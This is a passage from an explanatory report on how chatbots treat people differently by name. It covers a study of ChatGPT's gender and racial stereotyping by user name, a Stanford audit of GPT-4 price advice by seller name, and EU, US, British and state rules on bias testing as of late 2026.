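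For example, the request "5 simple projects for ece" could refer to early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time when the user was named Anthony and about half the time when the user was named Ashley. If every pair of responses that gave Anthony engineering and Ashley education counted as a harmful stereotype, the score would be about 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45.

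Such large differences were unusual. The study covered six models and 66 common tasks. GPT-4o mini's average gender score was well below 1% in all nine subject areas. Story writing had the highest scores. On 100,000 random chats, the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers did not differ significantly by gender or race.

Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers, reduced stereotype scores to about a fifth of their earlier level across 19 tasks chosen partly because they showed bias (a slope of 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.24). For example, when asked "What is 44:4", an early version of GPT-4o mini gave a user named Melissa an answer about adults and infants, and gave a user named Anthony one about chromosomes. The final version answered both users that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

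The gender results are more reliable than the racial ones. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.86 for gender, but at only 0.34 for comparisons of white- and Hispanic-associated names.

The study is a good model for testing how a chatbot treats people with different names, but it provides little evidence about errors on rare names. Each of the 30 names in the main gender test had more than 500,000 recorded births in the United States. The racial tests used some less common names but did not compare results by frequency. The researchers also removed messages that mentioned the user's name, where a chatbot might have to copy it, and replaced the name in answers with a placeholder before rating them. Both steps were sensible for studying stereotypes, but they made it impossible to measure misspelled names. An office could reuse the design with names from its frequency grid,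 keep the requests that contain names, and score spelling separately.

In a Stanford audit, Amit Haim, Alejandro Salinas and Julian Nyarko found much larger differences when they asked models for advice about another person, using 42 prompt templates and changing only that person's name (Stanford HAI, *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently*, 2024). GPT-4 suggested offering $150 for a used bicycle if the seller had a white-associated name and $75 if the seller had a Black-associated one. For a car, the figures were $18,000 and $16,000.

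The two studies are compatible because they looked at different uses. The Stanford researchers asked the model for a number about a third person and gave it little other information, while most ChatGPT users ask for help with their own tasks. When Eloundou and colleagues mixed decision-making questions from earlier research with real chats, a sorting algorithm separated the questions from the chats almost perfectly. A tester therefore can't assume that a chatbot that treats its users equally will also give equal advice about other people.

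The audit also found a partial remedy. When the prompt gave the car's value from a standard price guide, the difference between names disappeared, but descriptive details sometimes increased it. The price guide's effect resembles the earlier Bayesian account, in which strong evidence outweighs a prior. But the audit doesn't show that rarity caused the difference, and Nyarko attributes it to associations in the training text, such as lower prices in advertisements by Black sellers.

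### Law and standards in December 2026

None of the main laws sets a maximum error rate for names, and few require results by group.

| Rule | Tools it covers | Does it require results by group? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Tools for hiring, credit, public benefits, emergency calls and similar uses | Where appropriate, in the supplier's instructions |
| US Title VI | Tools used by organizations that receive federal money | No |
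| US Title VII | Tools used in employment | Guidelines that the government plans to withdraw ask employers to keep such records |
| Colorado and California rules on automated decisions | Tools for decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and health care | Not among their main duties, which concern notices, explanations and challenges |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Certain hiring and promotion tools | Yes, by sex and by race or ethnicity |
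| Equality Act 2010 (Great Britain) | Tools used in employment and services to the public | No set format |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any AI system, voluntarily | It recommends evaluating bias and documenting the results |

The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to use data that meet quality standards, to look for and correct biases, and to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. A tool that sorts emergency calls is high-risk, but a restaurant's booking line isn't, and a tool that only transcribes may qualify for an exemption for narrow procedural tasks. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, they now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products.

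The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them, also allows organizations to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias in AI systems that are not high-risk. This is allowed only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not work, so a tester should try synthetic data first. The regulation does not require organizations to run such a test.

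In Great Britain, the Equality Act prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a rule or practice that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Public bodies must also consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by never checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The case did not involve names, but a public body that releases an untested telephone tool could face a similar argument.

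The US federal government has moved the other way. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed liability for disparate impact, meaning unequal effects even without proof of intent, from its Title VI regulations, and the Department of Transportation has made the same change. The Justice Department's rule covers state and local agencies, schools and nonprofits that receive federal funds, and intentional discrimination remains unlawful (National Law Review, *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations*, 2025). Regulators made a similar change for lending in July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*).

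The law is less settled for employment. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC)'s disparate-impact guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race (*Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*). The opinion does not change Title VII itself or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Burrows, a former EEOC chair, takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), arguing that disparate-impact law is one of the few ways to hold automated hiring tools to account.

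Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the dispute has left employers unsure whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Testing by name frequency avoids part of this problem because it needs no racial labels, and confirming every caller's spelling treats all callers the same. Neither replaces a comparison between groups, but both are useful however the dispute is resolved.

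State law still matters, since the fourteen attorneys general maintain that unjustified disparate impact is unlawful. New rules on automated decisions also take effect in Colorado and California on January 1, 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), Colorado's rules cover tools that make, guide or assist a decision, but exclude clerical uses. A transcription tool might therefore fall outside them until a misspelled name affects somebody's access to care or benefits. Colorado also lets people who receive an unfavorable decision ask how to correct inaccurate personal data. California's rules are narrower, applying only to larger or data-heavy businesses that use tools to decide without meaningful human involvement.

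Colorado's detailed rules were still in draft in October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the state had published no estimate of what compliance would cost businesses. The Chamber represents those businesses, but its request for an estimate is reasonable. The cost of following the rules would still be a poor guide to the cost of a name test, which they do not specifically require.
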